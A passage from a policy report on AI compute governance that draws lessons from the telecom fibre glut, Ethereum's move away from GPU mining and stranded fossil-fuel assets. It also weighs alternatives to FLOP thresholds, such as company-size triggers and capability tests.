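Simple arithmetic would have shown that internet traffic could not have kept doubling every three months. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* starts from the roughly 15 terabytes a month that the American backbone carried at the end of 1994. Six years of such doubling would have multiplied that by almost 17 million, and each of 500 million users would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most of them had modems that could receive at most 28,000. Yet in 2000 the head of the carrier Level 3 cited the claimed growth rate to financial analysts as proof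 that the supply of fibre could not meet demand for years.

The industry also assumed that users would quickly fill any new capacity. In May 1998 the British academic network JANET doubled its link to North America and issued a press release describing brisk use of the new line. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, checked the daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third. The Swiss academic network SWITCH tripled its own transatlantic link later that year and saw only a brief spurt in traffic. Paying customers might respond differently, but both cases suggest that people need time to find uses for cheaper capacity.

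### Falling prices and bankruptcies

By June 2001 companies had spent $35 billion in two years on 100 million miles of fibre, but only 5 percent of it was active, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. The rest was "dark", meaning that no equipment was sending light through it. In *An unsolved mystery* (2003), an article in the trade magazine Laser Focus World, the research firm TeleGeography estimates that only 10 percent of strands carried traffic and that carriers used 10 percent of the available colours of light on those strands. If both figures describe the same networks, about 1 percent of the potential capacity was in use.

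These percentages make the waste look worse than it was. Trenches and rights of way cost far more than fibre, so a carrier that has to dig anyway can sensibly bury a cable of up to 432 strands and leave most of them dark. It can then add lasers one wavelength at a time as customers appear. Hogendorn (2006), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, also finds that the route miles companies built themselves were not excessive. He finds an excess only when he adds the capacity they swapped with and leased from each other.

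Data-centre owners can't hold spare capacity as cheaply as fibre owners could, because an idle chip costs as much to buy as a busy one. They probably wouldn't leave 95 percent of their chips unused, but a much smaller surplus could cost them as much as unused fibre cost network owners.

Some carriers denied there was a problem. Williams Communications and the consultancy TeleChoice maintained that a glut existed on only three American routes, and that more than 63 percent of routes between major cities were at or near capacity. *Is Fiber Glut Real?* reports that they thought dark fibre should not count towards a glut. But competitors could light their dark fibre whenever prices made that worthwhile, so even idle fibre held prices down. Williams filed for bankruptcy in April 2002.

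Bandwidth prices between major American and European cities fell about 70 percent in each of the three years to early 2002, a total drop of 97 percent. *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (Mark, 2002) gives the example of a 155-megabit line from New York to Los Angeles, which cost $1.8 million to lease for a year in 2000 and less than $150,000 two years later.

Demand did not grow fast enough to make up for the price cuts. Even if they had caused the entire yearly doubling of Internet traffic, the price elasticity of demand would have been only about 0.6, well below the 1 needed to keep revenue steady. Traffic had already been doubling before prices collapsed, so the true figure was probably lower.

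Starr (2002) reports in *The Great Telecom Implosion* that 23 telecom companies had gone bankrupt by September 2002 and half a million people had lost their jobs. WorldCom's bankruptcy that July was the largest in American history at the time. The glut was only part of the reason, because the company had also falsified its accounts. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) attribute the boom to both new technology and new regulation.

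### What the new owners did with the fibre

Bankruptcy removed the debt but left the cables in place. The Canadian company 360networks spent $850 million on a transatlantic cable that later sold for $18 million, or 2 percent of its cost. Odlyzko's *Crisis and Mythology in the Telecom World* puts the cable's running costs at $10 million a year. At 10 percent interest, an owner who had borrowed the full construction cost would have needed $95 million a year for interest and operations. A buyer who borrowed the $18 million at the same rate would have needed less than $12 million a year, and could have broken even charging about an eighth as much.

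Level 3, whose chief executive had cited the false forecast, survived and bought other companies' networks. In December 2005 it acquired WilTel, formerly Williams Communications, and two months later it bought 300 gigabits per second of capacity on a transatlantic cable. *Light at End of Fiber Slump* (2006) reports that Google also expected to use dark fibre in the long term, and that buyers felt some urgency because prices seemed about to rise. By April 2006 carriers were lighting more of the fibre they had bought cheaply, and there was talk of new cables across the Pacific, according to Techdirt's *Expensive Dark Fiber Becoming Cheap Lit Fiber* (2006).

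Internet companies benefited even if they owned no fibre. In late 2002, Odlyzko calculated that an Internet provider could carry a broadband customer's long-distance traffic for about $3 a month. At that price, long-distance capacity was no longer a serious obstacle for a new company whose service sent a lot of data. Most of the remaining cost came from the local connection to the customer's home, where there was no comparable glut.

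The surplus took years to disappear. In September 2004 a TeleGeography analyst told Wired that carriers had lit only about 11 percent of the cables linking major cities in the United States and Europe. International demand then grew more than 22-fold in seven years, or about 56 percent a year, and operators kept up by adding wavelengths of light to their networks, as Cablefax's *TeleGeography long haul bandwidth demand grows* reports. By Odlyzko's figures, the ratio of capacity to demand had risen 125-fold between 1997 and 2001. Demand growing at 56 percent a year would take 11 years to close that gap.

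Buried fibre can sit unused for that long and still work. The equipment attached to it ages much faster, and Odlyzko considered the equipment surplus less severe partly because so much of it became obsolete. Undersea cables are harder to upgrade because they contain amplifiers on the seabed. In 2002 the owners of TAT-8, the first transatlantic fibre cable, switched it off after 14 years. A single colour of light on the newest cables carried about 18 times as much data as the whole of TAT-8.

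### The Global Crossing review

Foreign buyers often acquired the bankrupt networks. Caslon Analytics cites an OECD figure that American owners sold international networks worth more than $30 billion to non-American buyers for $4 billion between 2000 and 2004. The American government, which had the power to approve such sales, excluded one bidder for Global Crossing and set conditions for another.

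Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. Its fibre network reached 27 countries and more than 200 major cities, according to the telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2003). The network had cost nearly $4 billion to build. In August 2002 Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong and ST Telemedia of Singapore agreed to buy 61.5 percent of the reorganised company for $250 million. That price implies the whole company was worth about $407 million, about a tenth of what the network had cost.

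The FBI, the CIA and the Pentagon, whose agencies used Global Crossing's undersea cables, all opposed the sale at first, Internet News' *FCC Approves Global Crossing Deal* reports. Hutchison was the main concern because of its reported ties to the Chinese government, which Light Reading's *Finances are moving along, but a hoped-for buyout may be delayed* describes. Global Crossing hired Richard Perle, chairman of a Pentagon advisory board, to help overcome the opposition, and his role also caused controversy.

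The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews foreign takeovers that might affect national security. Hutchison tried to avoid a formal investigation by offering to give four of the ten board seats to American citizens approved by the government, but on 28 April 2003 CFIUS announced a 45-day investigation (WilmerHale, 2003). Two days later Hutchison gave up its planned 30.75 percent stake, according to Converge Digest, and ST Telemedia took it over.

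The government still wanted terms from ST Telemedia. The Justice Department, the FBI, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security negotiated a Network Security Agreement with the companies, and some agencies asked the FCC to delay its decision until they had settled their concerns. ST Telemedia agreed to give American law enforcement access to the network for investigations and to have American citizens with security clearances on the board. The FCC approved the sale in October 2003, fourteen months after the original agreement.

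It is debatable how much of this was protection. According to WilmerHale, the Singaporean company raised no real security issues, and some committee members apparently wanted access to the network for American intelligence services. Critics thought the conditions were too weak. In a statement that the FCC (2003) published with the decision, one critic objected that the government of Singapore owned ST Telemedia, and that other companies controlled by foreign governments could later acquire up to another 25 percent without FCC review.

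The review left the government with a continuing role. The FCC's *Level 3 and Global Crossing* (2011) shows that the security agencies again asked for licence conditions when Level 3 bought Global Crossing that year. The regulator approved the sale three days after the request.

Officials could easily impose conditions on Global Crossing because it was one company with one network. It needed licences to operate and official consent to transfer them. It was also bankrupt, so a long delay could have ruined it. A company selling used AI servers to American buyers has no comparable licence to transfer. If the buyers are foreign, export controls may apply, but CFIUS would not normally examine a sale of equipment alone, because it reviews investments in American businesses.

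### Ethereum's switch away from mining

Until September 2022, computers called miners kept Ethereum's records secure. They competed to solve numerical puzzles, and the winner added the next batch of transactions and received new coins. Most miners used graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that draw video game images and also suit many other kinds of calculation. Ethereum miners earned $18 billion in 2021, slightly more than Bitcoin miners did, according to K33's *Ethereum miners are not looking forward to the merge* (2022).

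On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to a method called proof of stake in an update known as the Merge. The network now chooses who adds each batch of transactions from among people who have deposited coins as security. They lose part of the deposit if they cheat. The change eliminated the puzzles and the income people had earned by solving them.

Nobody had an exact count of the chips. The blog post *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022) puts the number at roughly 20 million, using 23 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. A calculation in CryptoSlate's *GPU mining could eventually be profitable* assumes 10 million. At that electricity use, the average chip and its share of other equipment would have drawn about 130 watts if there were 20 million chips, or 260 watts if there were 10 million. Both are plausible for graphics cards, so we can't tell from the electricity use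 which count is right.

Ethereum's power use fell by more than 99 percent. *The Power Of Ethereum's Merge Revisited* (2022), discussing a study by Alex de Vries, notes that cryptocurrencies as a whole saved much less because Bitcoin continued to use mining.

Miners could not move to Bitcoin, which requires specialised chips. They could mine smaller cryptocurrencies with the same GPUs, but these together paid out only about $775,000 a day. If 10 million chips had switched, each would have earned less than 8 cents a day. A powerful card tuned to draw 260 watts uses 6.2 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs 19 cents even at the very low price of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

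So many miners switched to other cryptocurrencies after the Merge that mining returns collapsed. Within a day, the average reward on Ethereum Classic fell from about 58 cents to just over 1 cent, according to The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge*. An analyst quoted in The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after the Merge* expected that up to 90 percent of the network's GPUs would have no use in mining, which would be 9 to 18 million chips.

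Many miners sold their cards second-hand. PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* (2022) reports that prices for many models had already halved between the start of 2022 and the Merge. Owners had known for years that the Merge was coming, so most stopped buying new cards and some sold early. Prices also fell because the worldwide chip shortage was easing and cryptocurrencies had lost value. An unannounced algorithmic gain would give owners no such chance to prepare, so more of the fall in prices would come at once.

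After the Merge cut Ethereum's power demand by 99 percent, the mining chips still existed. Some were in storage, and others were on their way to new owners who would use them a few at a time. Anyone tracking computing hardware by its electricity use could have wrongly concluded that nearly all of it was gone.

### From mining to AI

Some mining companies moved into AI, though mostly with different chips. CoreWeave, the cloud company whose loans the previous section described, began in 2017 by mining Ethereum. It started renting out GPUs for other work in 2019, three years before the Merge, and later bought large numbers of Nvidia's data-centre chips for AI developers. Its experience of running thousands of GPUs helped it more in the new business than its old mining cards did.

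The Canadian miner Hive planned to test other cryptocurrencies just before the Merge. It later offered some of its professional-grade Nvidia cards for AI work, so part of its mining hardware did move directly to AI.

Bitcoin miners' valuable asset was their access to electricity. Core Scientific, a miner, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022 and emerged just over a year later. In June 2024 it agreed to provide 200 megawatts of capacity for CoreWeave's chips over 12 years. Its mining machines could only mine, but its sites already had large grid connections, which can take years to obtain. Regulators trying to predict where new AI data centres may appear could therefore start by looking at failing businesses with large grid connections.

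Ethereum's surplus cards were much less useful for training large AI models than one would expect from their number. Suppose an average card performed 20 trillion operations per second, about one fiftieth of an H100's speed. Ten million cards would then match the combined speed of about 200,000 H100s. But a card with 8 gigabytes of memory can hold only about half a billion parameters during ordinary training, at the 16 bytes per parameter used earlier. Larger models have to be split across many cards that constantly exchange results, but miners had connected their cards through slow links because mining needs little communication.

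### What would be different with AI chips

A surplus of H100s would be more dangerous than a surplus of gaming cards, because H100s have more memory and come in servers with fast connections. If a bankrupt cloud company owned 100,000 H100s and its lenders sold them in lots of 800, each of the 125 new owners could perform 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at the usual 30 percent of peak speed. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, that would be enough to train a model that used to require 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors would have to watch 125 owners instead of one company, and each owner could train such a model while staying well below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

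The price of entry would also fall. In 2025, 800 H100s cost about $25 million. If prices halved, as they did for many graphics cards, the same chips would cost $12.5 million. If prices fell as far as they did for 360networks' cable, the chips would cost about half a million dollars. A drop that large is unlikely, because AI chips have many other uses, while a cable can carry data only between its two ends.

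Global Crossing's network could not be moved out of the countries it served, so American officials kept legal power over the cables that landed in the United States even after its owners changed. But a server with eight H100s fits in a van, and once a lender sells it to a dealer who then resells it, the government may no longer know which country it is in. The best time to attach conditions to chips is therefore before the first sale, while one owner or lender still holds them all.

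A bankruptcy court could provide that opportunity, since it normally has to approve a large sale outside the company's ordinary business. The government could ask for the chips to go to a buyer who would keep them in a monitored data centre, or it could buy them itself. Creditors would object to anything that lowered the price or took too long. The Global Crossing sale took fourteen months, which is almost a quarter of a chip's life if it lasts five years. Dark fibre was still useful after that delay, but chips would have lost much of their value to newer models, so officials would need to prepare their conditions in advance.

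Rapid ageing also limits the danger, because chips stored for several years fall far behind new ones. Better algorithms would still let the owner of those chips train a stronger model than before.

Power and cooling needs will probably determine which chips spread most widely. At the 1.45 kilowatts per H100 given earlier, an eight-chip server draws about 12 kilowatts, and a small business could run one or two with some electrical work and air conditioning. Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 system puts 72 Blackwell chips in one rack that draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. Because few buildings can support that, these systems would be more likely to end up in another data centre, while air-cooled H100 servers could go to many more places.

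## What do stranded fossil fuel assets teach about owners, investors and regulators?

Owners of coal mines, oil fields and power plants have fought rules that would make their assets worthless, and have asked for public money when they lost. Data-centre owners would probably do the same if a government capped AI training. Cheaper technology has also ruined some energy companies without any new rule, and an efficiency shock might ruin some chip owners in the same way. Researchers have studied these losses in energy but not in AI, so the conclusions about compute are inferences from the energy industry.

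### Carbon that cannot be burned

Global warming depends closely on the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted. Any limit on temperature therefore implies a carbon budget, the most carbon dioxide that people can still emit. If known fossil fuel reserves contain more carbon than the budget allows, their owners must leave some in the ground or warming will exceed the limit.

McGlade and Ekins (2014) cite a 2009 estimate by Malte Meinshausen and colleagues that burning all proved reserves would release about 2,800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, almost double the budget for 2°C. *Unburnable Carbon*, a 2011 report for investors by the think tank Carbon Tracker, used a stricter budget that allowed only a 20 percent chance of exceeding 2°C. That left 565 billion tonnes until 2050, a fifth of what the reserves contained. According to Carbon Tracker's *Key Resources*, the reserves of the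 200 largest listed coal, oil and gas companies came to 745 billion tonnes, more than the whole world could emit under that budget. Carbon Tracker called the resulting overvaluation of these companies a "carbon bubble".

*The geographical distribution of fossil fuels unused when limiting global warming* (McGlade and Ekins, 2015) estimates which reserves would stay in the ground, which dividing the budget by the reserves doesn't show. It uses a model that finds the cheapest way to meet the world's energy demand within a temperature limit, given the size, location and extraction cost of each kind of deposit. *Unextractable Fossil Fuels in a 1.5 °C World* (Welsby et al., 2021) updates the analysis with a tighter limit and newer data.

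| Study and temperature limit | Oil left unused by 2050 | Gas | Coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGlade and Ekins, 2°C | 33% | 49% | 82% |
| The same, without carbon capture | 35% | 52% | 88% |
| Welsby and colleagues, 1.5°C | 58% | 59% | 89% |

Coal does worst because it releases the most carbon dioxide for the energy it provides. The burden also varies by country. In the 2°C case with carbon capture, Canada leaves 74 percent of its oil reserves unused and the United States only 6 percent, mainly because Canada's oil sands are expensive to exploit. Governments might divide the losses differently, since the model assumes the world always chooses the cheapest option.

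Leaving a reserve unburned does not always cause a financial loss, because investors put little value on profits that are decades away. At the production rates in one of the studies discussed below, oil reserves would last 44 years and coal reserves 122. An investor who discounts future income by 10 percent a year would pay 1.5 cents today for a dollar of profit due in 44 years, and almost nothing for one due in 122. The money at risk is mostly in the wells, pipelines and power plants that owners expect to earn from over the next 15 or 20 years.

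### Losses from technology and losses from policy

Mercure, Pollitt and colleagues, in *Macroeconomic impact of stranded fossil-fuel assets* (2018), estimated how much of the loss would occur even if governments adopted no new climate policy. They supposed that investors had relied on a forecast by the International Energy Agency, in which demand for fossil fuels kept growing. Their own model instead extended recent trends in the spread of solar power, electric cars and other technologies. The loss is the difference between the sales that investors expected and the sales that took place:

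loss = (expected price × expected quantity) − (actual price × actual quantity)

The researchers added up these losses until 2035 and discounted them by 10 percent a year. They also considered what would happen if Saudi Arabia and other low-cost producers "sold out", meaning they pumped faster as demand weakened in order to sell their oil while they could. This would lower the price and drive out producers with higher costs.

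| What happens instead of the forecast | Low-cost producers keep their usual pace | Low-cost producers sell out |
|---|---|---|
| Technology follows its recent course, with no new climate policy | $0.8 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| Governments also adopt policies to stay below 2°C | $2.7 trillion | $4.1 trillion |

If low-cost producers sell out, technology causes about half of the largest loss without any new government action. This overstates the effect of technology alone, because the model's trends already include the results of earlier policies, such as solar subsidies. The figures also count lost sales, only part of which owners would have kept as profit.

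Much of the damage would also come from abroad. Because oil has a world price, the United States would lose much of its industry, whatever its own climate policy, if other countries bought less and low-cost producers rushed to sell their reserves. Mercure and colleagues conclude that promoting fossil fuels at home would make this worse. Similarly, refusing to regulate AI would not protect a country's data centres from an efficiency shock, since a more efficient algorithm, once published, would reduce the need for chips everywhere.

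The size of the loss also depends on what investors expected. If they had foreseen the technological trend but not the climate policies, the largest loss in the table would fall from $4.1 trillion to $3.3 trillion. Similarly, chip owners who already plan for algorithms to become three times as efficient every year would lose nothing when that happens.

### Who ends up with the loss

The company that runs an oil field often bears only part of the loss when the field closes. In *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies* (2022), Semieniuk, Holden and eight colleagues traced who bears the rest. They calculated how much profit each of 43,439 oil and gas production sites would lose if investors came to believe that the European Union and East Asia would keep their promises to reach net-zero emissions. The losses totaled $1.4 trillion, discounted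 at 6 percent a year. The researchers then followed the losses from the sites to the companies that owned them, then to those companies' shareholders, and finally to governments and individuals.

The rich countries of the OECD had 39 percent of the losses by location of the fields, but 55 percent by final owner. The United Kingdom's share was nine times as large by company headquarters as by field location. Governments bore about a third of the total, and private individuals more than half. Pension funds directly owned $90 billion of the losses. At 239 companies, losses exceeded equity.

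The same method could show who would lose money from a glut of chips, by tracing each data centre's leases and loans to the banks, insurers and pension funds behind them. This matters politically because the people who ultimately bear the losses may live far from the data centre and not know that they own part of it.

Semieniuk and Holden expect these final owners to lobby for bailouts. Fully compensating them would cost most rich countries no more than 1 to 2 percent of a year's GDP, so investors might reasonably expect compensation. Those who do have less reason to stop funding oil fields that climate policy would make unprofitable. Semieniuk and Holden document no case of this, but it would be a serious danger for compute too, because companies that expected the government to buy their surplus chips could safely order too many.

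Newer estimates of the amounts at stake are generally higher. According to Tocco's *A $770 Billion Climate Cost Lands on just 25 Power Companies* (2026), a study in Nature Sustainability found that the 25 most exposed owners of power plants risk losing more than $770 billion if the world limits warming to 1.5°C. Oil Change International's *Existing Fossil Fuels Threaten Pollution 7x the 1.5°C Carbon Budget* (2026) calculates that the mines and fields already in operation or development would emit nearly seven times the remaining carbon budget for that limit. The organisation campaigns against fossil fuels, but its result is unsurprising because the budget has kept shrinking while companies opened new projects.

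Owners lose this money only if governments enforce the limits or customers stop buying, and so far neither has happened on the scale these studies assume. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* projects about 2.5°C of warming, although solar power, batteries and electric cars are still spreading faster than forecasters expected. Semieniuk (2026), in *Stranded Assets, Princely Profits*, revisits the consensus that there would be too much oil and gas, and describes the future of these markets as more uncertain than ever. If companies stop drilling before customers stop buying, the remaining producers could profit greatly. The compute shortage of 2026 benefited chip owners in the same way, even though algorithms were improving quickly.

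### How owners resist

The American coal industry helped defeat a federal emissions rule but still lost out to natural gas and renewable energy. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency issued the Clean Power Plan, which aimed to cut power-plant emissions to 32 percent below their 2005 level by 2030. Coal companies, utilities and more than two dozen states sued. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in February 2016, before any state had to comply, and the Trump administration repealed it in 2019. By the end of that year, cheap natural gas and renewable energy had cut power-plant emissions by about a third, meeting the target eleven years early. Murray Energy, a coal company that had sued over the plan, filed for bankruptcy in October 2019.

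Owners who lose to a cheaper technology may turn to politicians for help. Two nuclear plants in Ohio were struggling to compete with cheap natural gas, and in July 2019 the state legislature gave them subsidies worth about $1 billion, paid for by electricity customers. The same law supported two old coal plants and weakened the state's renewable energy targets. Prosecutors later showed that the utility FirstEnergy and its subsidiary had secretly paid about $60 million to a group controlled by the speaker of the Ohio House, Larry Householder. He was sentenced to 20 years in prison in 2023.

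Data-centre owners would lose less from a cap on the size of training runs than coal companies would from a ban on coal. A coal mine can produce only coal, but chips can switch from training models to running them for customers, and final training runs use few of the chips. Owners would still have reason to oppose a cap, because many have borrowed on the assumption that demand will grow quickly, and a cap might slow that growth.

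An efficiency shock would probably change which rules developers and data-centre owners oppose. If a frontier model took 4,300 chips to train instead of 43,000, a ban on runs with 43,000 chips would hardly affect them, and they might stop opposing it. But the ban would also be much less useful. To restore its effect, the government would have to lower the limit tenfold, which would threaten many more companies and revive the opposition.

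Opposition to export controls would probably grow straight away. An owner of thousands of idle chips needs customers, and Chinese developers would be among the most likely. American cloud companies would have a much better reason to fight the rule limiting how much computing power they can rent to Chinese companies from data centres abroad. Nvidia would have a similar reason to seek permission to sell more chips to China. An efficiency shock could therefore weaken the controls technically while increasing the political pressure to relax them.

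### Paying owners to close

A 2020 law requires Germany to stop burning coal for electricity by 2038. The government agreed to pay the energy company RWE €2.6 billion and another company, LEAG, up to €1.75 billion for closing plants that burn lignite, a soft and especially polluting coal. The European Commission opened an investigation in 2021, partly because it doubted that the companies deserved compensation for profits they might have made far in the future. It approved RWE's payment in December 2023. By then RWE had agreed to close its plants in 2030, eight years early, for no additional money. Many analysts had expected rising carbon prices to make the plants unprofitable by around 2030 anyway.

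For most hard coal plants, Germany held auctions instead. Each owner named the payment it would accept for closing, and the government chose the cheapest offers. In the first auction, in 2020, it paid €317 million to close 4.8 gigawatts of capacity, or about €66,000 per megawatt, well below the maximum of €165,000. Owners had reason to bid low because the maximum fell in later auctions and the law would eventually allow the government to close the remaining plants without payment.

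Other owners have claimed compensation under the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets foreign investors in energy projects sue governments before private arbitrators. After the Netherlands passed a law in 2019 to end coal power by 2030, the German company RWE claimed €1.4 billion for a plant that had opened only a few years earlier, and Uniper, another German company, also sued. A court in The Hague rejected both companies' claims under Dutch law in 2022, partly because they should have foreseen restrictions on carbon emissions when they decided to build. Both later dropped their treaty claims.

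Rockhopper, a British oil company, did better at first. In 2022 arbitrators awarded it €190 million because Italy had refused it permission to develop an offshore oil field after banning drilling near the coast. They based the award on the profits the company might have earned, not just the money it had spent. A review committee annulled the award in 2025. The European Union has left the Energy Charter Treaty, but the treaty continues to protect many existing investments for 20 years after a member leaves.

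The Energy Charter Treaty does not cover AI chips, though other investment treaties might protect a foreign-owned data centre. An owner's claim would be weaker than a coal company's if the rule banned only large training runs, because the data centre could still earn money from inference. After an efficiency shock it would be weaker still, since the government could argue that a better algorithm had made the chips lose their value. If the shock and the rule came in the same year, their effects would be hard to separate, and owners would blame the rule for as much of the loss as possible.

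Governments could probably afford to buy surplus chips in an auction like Germany's. If 100,000 used H100s sold for half their 2025 price, they would cost about $1.6 billion, less than Germany agreed to pay RWE alone. The offer could exclude chips ordered after its announcement, so that nobody bought more just to sell them to the government.

The government would need to take the chips rather than just pay owners to switch them off. A coal plant that has closed permanently emits nothing, and anyone can see whether its chimney is smoking, but chips in storage can be running again within days, in another building or country. Chips would also be even easier to sell on than oil fields. Semieniuk and Holden warn of "ownership leakage" in the oil industry, where companies that want to look greener sell their fields to others who continue to pump.

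### Does advance notice make things worse?

The Dutch ruling suggests that governments should warn owners early, because investors who knew about a coming restriction have a weaker claim to compensation. But early warning might encourage owners to extract as much fuel as possible before the restriction begins. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn made this argument in 2008, and it became known as the green paradox.

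A simple example shows how it works. Suppose the owners of 100 barrels of oil can sell them this decade or next. In each decade the price is 100 − q dollars if they sell q barrels, extraction costs nothing, and they value next decade's income 10 percent less than this decade's. They divide their sales so that a barrel is worth the same to them in either decade:

100 − q₁ = (100 − q₂) ÷ 1.1, where q₁ + q₂ = 100

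They sell about 52 barrels in the first decade. If the government announces a tax of $20 a barrel for the second decade, they sell about 62 in the first, and the price falls from $48 to $38. They still sell all 100 barrels, so the tax only causes some of the oil to be burned sooner. In reality some oil is expensive to extract, and a tax would leave part of it in the ground.

There is some evidence that owners behave this way, but the effect appears to be small. *Should We Be Worried About the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2014) examined a law the United States passed in 1990 to limit sulphur pollution from power plants from 1995. Between those years, coal prices fell and power plants may have used somewhat more coal, but the study found no evidence of a shift to coal with more sulphur. *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (Norman and Schlenker,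 2024) found that oil prices fell when an American climate bill became more likely to pass in 2009 and 2010. It estimated that passing the bill would have raised the world's oil consumption at the time by 2 to 4 percent. Mercure and colleagues assumed the rush to sell out in their scenarios, so it is not further evidence.

Advance notice also discourages investors from building new plants. Nico Bauer and colleagues compared this effect with faster extraction in *Divestment Prevails over the Green Paradox When Anticipating Strong Future Climate Policies* (2018). In their models, companies began to avoid coal plants about ten years before a strict policy took effect, and this reduced emissions by more than faster extraction raised them. The simulated investors believe the government's announcement, but many real investors have had good reason to doubt such announcements.

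Chip owners can't speed up in quite the same way as oil producers, who can pump oil now that they would otherwise have left for later. Unused chip time can't be saved, so owners already try to keep their chips busy. But developers can bring forward a training run, and buyers can stockpile hardware, as Chinese companies did after news leaked of the American plan to restrict high-bandwidth memory.

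Such a rush could do more lasting harm with AI than with oil. Burning a barrel a few years early may hardly change total emissions, but people can copy a model trained the week before a cap takes effect and keep using it for years. An efficiency shock would also let developers train more models before the cap. After a tenfold gain, a cluster that had needed 90 days to train a model could train an equally capable one in nine, so even a month's notice would give it time to train three.

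Long notice of a cap would spare chip owners almost all losses. Germany gave its coal companies up to 18 years' notice, but their plants could have run for longer. Most chips wear out or become outdated within about five years, so a cap announced five years ahead would strand few of the chips in use at the time, although owners would have to stop buying more chips than they could use under the cap. But if algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, training would be 243 times as efficient by the time the cap began. The government would do better to impose the cap quickly and pay for some of the losses.

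### Spreading the loss over many years

American regulators have another way to close power plants early. When a utility closes a plant early, its customers usually still owe part of the cost, and the utility earns a profit on that balance until they pay it off. Some states let the utility issue bonds for the balance and repay them from a special charge on electricity bills. State law guarantees the charge, so lenders accept a low interest rate. The utility gets its money back at once, and customers pay less than if it had kept earning a profit on the closed plant.

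New Mexico passed such a law in 2019 for the San Juan coal plant, which closed in 2022. The utility PNM sold $343 million of bonds in 2023, and part of the money went to workers who had lost their jobs. The arrangement reduced opposition to the closure, but customers still had to pay for a plant that no longer produced electricity.

This would help much less with chips, because they don't last long enough. Suppose a utility is still owed $300 million for a coal plant, to be repaid over 20 years. If bonds reduce its financing cost from 9 to 5 percent, the yearly payment falls by more than a quarter, from about $33 million to $24 million. The company in the earlier example bought 800 H100s on credit. Cutting its interest rate from 10 to 5 percent would lower its yearly payments only from $6.6 million to $5.8 million. That is still twice what it would earn after rents collapsed, so it would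 go bankrupt anyway. A longer loan would leave it paying for chips that nobody used any more.

A cloud company also has no customers who can be made to pay a special charge, so taxpayers would have to guarantee its bonds. Refinancing would work better for the power plants and lines that a utility has built to supply a data centre. These last for decades, and the utility has customers who can repay the bonds, though they might reasonably object to paying for the data centre owner's mistakes. A utility that was sure of recovering its money would have less reason to join the owner in fighting a cap on training.

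## What could governments measure or restrict besides the size of a training run?

Governments could regulate large AI companies whatever their models cost to train, test what the models can do, or limit how low pretraining loss can go. They could also control how much compute companies spend on research, restrict the research itself, or prepare society for dangerous capabilities. An efficiency shock would weaken most of these measures less than it would weaken a FLOP threshold. But most of them work only on developers that officials already know about, and cheap training makes it easier for an unknown group to build a dangerous model.

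### Rules for companies instead of models

California already bases some duties on a company's size, but only if the company has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A government could drop that condition and cover every AI developer whose revenue or research spending exceeds a set amount. The duties would then apply to all of a covered developer's AI work, including models it never releases.

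Other laws use company size in this way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) gives the example of American banks with at least $250 billion in assets, which the Federal Reserve supervises more closely than smaller ones. The report, which Governor Newsom requested to guide the state's AI policy, advises lawmakers to plan for replacing a metric that stops working, not only for changing its threshold.

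Research spending is probably a better trigger than revenue, because a start-up can raise billions from investors before it sells anything. By the figures given earlier, Anthropic spent about $4 billion on compute for research and development in 2025. Z.AI was spending about $365 million a year and MiniMax about $190 million. A $1 billion trigger would cover only Anthropic, while a $100 million trigger would cover all three.

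An efficiency shock would hardly change these figures, because a company racing its competitors would spend the savings on more experiments. The main objection is that the rule misses newcomers. At $2 per chip-hour, a run that used to take 10^26 FLOP would cost about $19 million after a tenfold efficiency gain, so a newcomer could pay for five such runs and stay below a $100 million trigger.

When progress is ordinary, newcomers mostly use methods that larger companies discovered first, so they arrive later and regulators have some time to prepare. Regulators would have much less time if someone published or leaked a breakthrough. A law could cover more of these newcomers by also applying to any company whose model does well enough on a capability test.

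### Tests of what a model can do

Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself. A government could require safeguards for any model that can guide a beginner through making a virus, whether it took 10^26 or 10^23 FLOP to train. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an association of AI developers, describes how such a test could work. Novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers compare the two groups' success rates. Some developers have published safety frameworks that list in advance the capabilities they will treat as dangerous.

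IFP recommends a similar rule for research that AI systems do on AI. The government would decide which activities are likely to cause severe harm. If a company engaged in one of them, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to safety research or serving customers. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve could still agree on such a rule, because it would restrict no one unless a company began one of those activities.

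Better algorithms make it harder for regulators to know whom to test, though they don't change what a test measures. Regulators can easily name the companies able to use 43,000 chips for a single run. If 4,300 chips were enough, many more companies could do the same, and some would have no reason to come forward.

Critics also object that a test finds a dangerous capability only after a developer has created it. By then a thief may have copied the model, or the developer may have been using it internally for weeks. To find the capability sooner, developers can test a model at intervals during training. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit independent evaluators, who would have access similar to an employee's and could test unreleased models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested that companies wait some days before using a new internal model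 for research on AI capabilities.

Tests can also miss abilities. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that leading companies justify releasing a model partly by arguing that its risk is below some upper limit. Failing a hard test supports that argument, but passing it shows only that the model is at least as capable as the test requires. If the longest task in a test takes a person 16 hours and the model completes it, testers can't tell whether it could also complete one that takes 20 hours or 200.

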